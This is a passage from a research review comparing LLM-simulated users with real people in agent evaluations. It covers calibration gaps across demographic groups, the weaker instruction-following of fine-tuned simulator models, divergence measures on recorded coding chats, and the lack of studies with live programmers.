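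The worse fit for Indian participants is less certain. Each group had about 40 people doing four tasks each, which gave only about 27 conversations at each level of difficulty, so a six-point difference in calibration error could be due to chance.

Part of the overall error also comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. On tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants. Because these tasks were chosen for those five failures, the agent would probably do somewhat better on a repeat, even with the same simulated user. This affects the comparison between groups less, because every group faced the same tasks.

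The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users to find out who had caused each failure. People caused 62.2% of the failures in their conversations and the agent caused 24.5%, while simulated users caused 40.0% of the failures in theirs and the agent caused 48.9%. Training with simulated users like these would give an agent less practice at recovering from a user's mistakes, which could also matter for code, for instance when a developer names the wrong file.

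A single change to the prompt is unlikely to fix this for everyone. Limiting the simulated user's politeness reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants, but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user an Indian name and city improved the match with Indian participants by 7.9 points, but using a Kenyan name and city worsened the match with Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

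### Models made for user simulation

Four of the models that Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested were fine-tuned to imitate users or behave like humans. They scored from 46.9 (HumanLM-opinion) to 67.2 (CoSER-8B), below the best general models.

Size alone doesn't seem to explain the scores, though all four models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of about the same size, scored 69.5, and CoSER-8B beat 13 of the 27 general models, including Claude Opus 4 at 59.2.

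The models' training tasks probably matter more. CoSER was trained to play literary characters and UserLM to continue ordinary chats, whereas a τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions. The agent succeeded less often with these four models than with people, which the researchers attribute to the models' weak instruction-following. UserLM sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Newer simulators may do better. Phan and colleagues train theirs on many kinds of simulation task and evaluated it with measures from this study.

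On conversations about code, the models rank quite differently. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with 5,000 recorded coding chats from WildChat. A language model described each user's behaviour, and the researchers grouped similar descriptions. They then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, to measure how differently real and simulated users were spread across the groups.

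The divergence between two sets of real users was 0.028. The simulators closest to real users were Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.246), HumanLM-opinion (0.247) and GPT-5.4 (0.248). On the User-Sim Index, which scores simulators in customer service, HumanLM-opinion came last and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 61.7, so a customer service score is a poor basis for choosing a simulator for code. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the divergence to 0.226, perhaps because the mixture covers a wider range of behaviour.

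### The missing comparison with programmers

Mehri and colleagues' results also suggest that only some of simulated users' habits carry over to code. When simulating users, Gemini 3.1 Pro was too friendly, thanked the assistant too often, and rarely wrote the terse, commanding messages that real users write. But it rejected proposed solutions and pointed out errors about as often as people did, so a lack of pushback may be less of a problem with code. Some of the measured gap may have come from the use of different assistants, because the real users were talking to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to Qwen3.5-122B.

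As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a version of Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study in which programmers take the simulated user's place in coding tasks and then rate the agent. Studies of recorded sessions compare simulated messages with the ones developers wrote in those sessions. Huang, Du and Lan, for example, found that about 60% of simulated follow-ups contained everything the real developer had asked for.

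The closest study with live participants, *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), had only eight: four professional programmers and four people with little programming experience. They answered questions about generated code, and a simulated user answered the same kinds of question with access to the reference solution. Three judges scored the answers for correctness without knowing who had written them.

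For one of the three tools compared, the simulated user's scores agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with each other (0.69 against 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was better for the second tool (0.80 against 0.64) and clearly worse for the third, in which users review comments on the code (0.64 against 0.87). Equal scores can come from different answers. The participants also rated the tools, but Yuan and colleagues report no ratings from the simulated user, so it remains unknown whether simulated users rate code as generously as they rate customer service.
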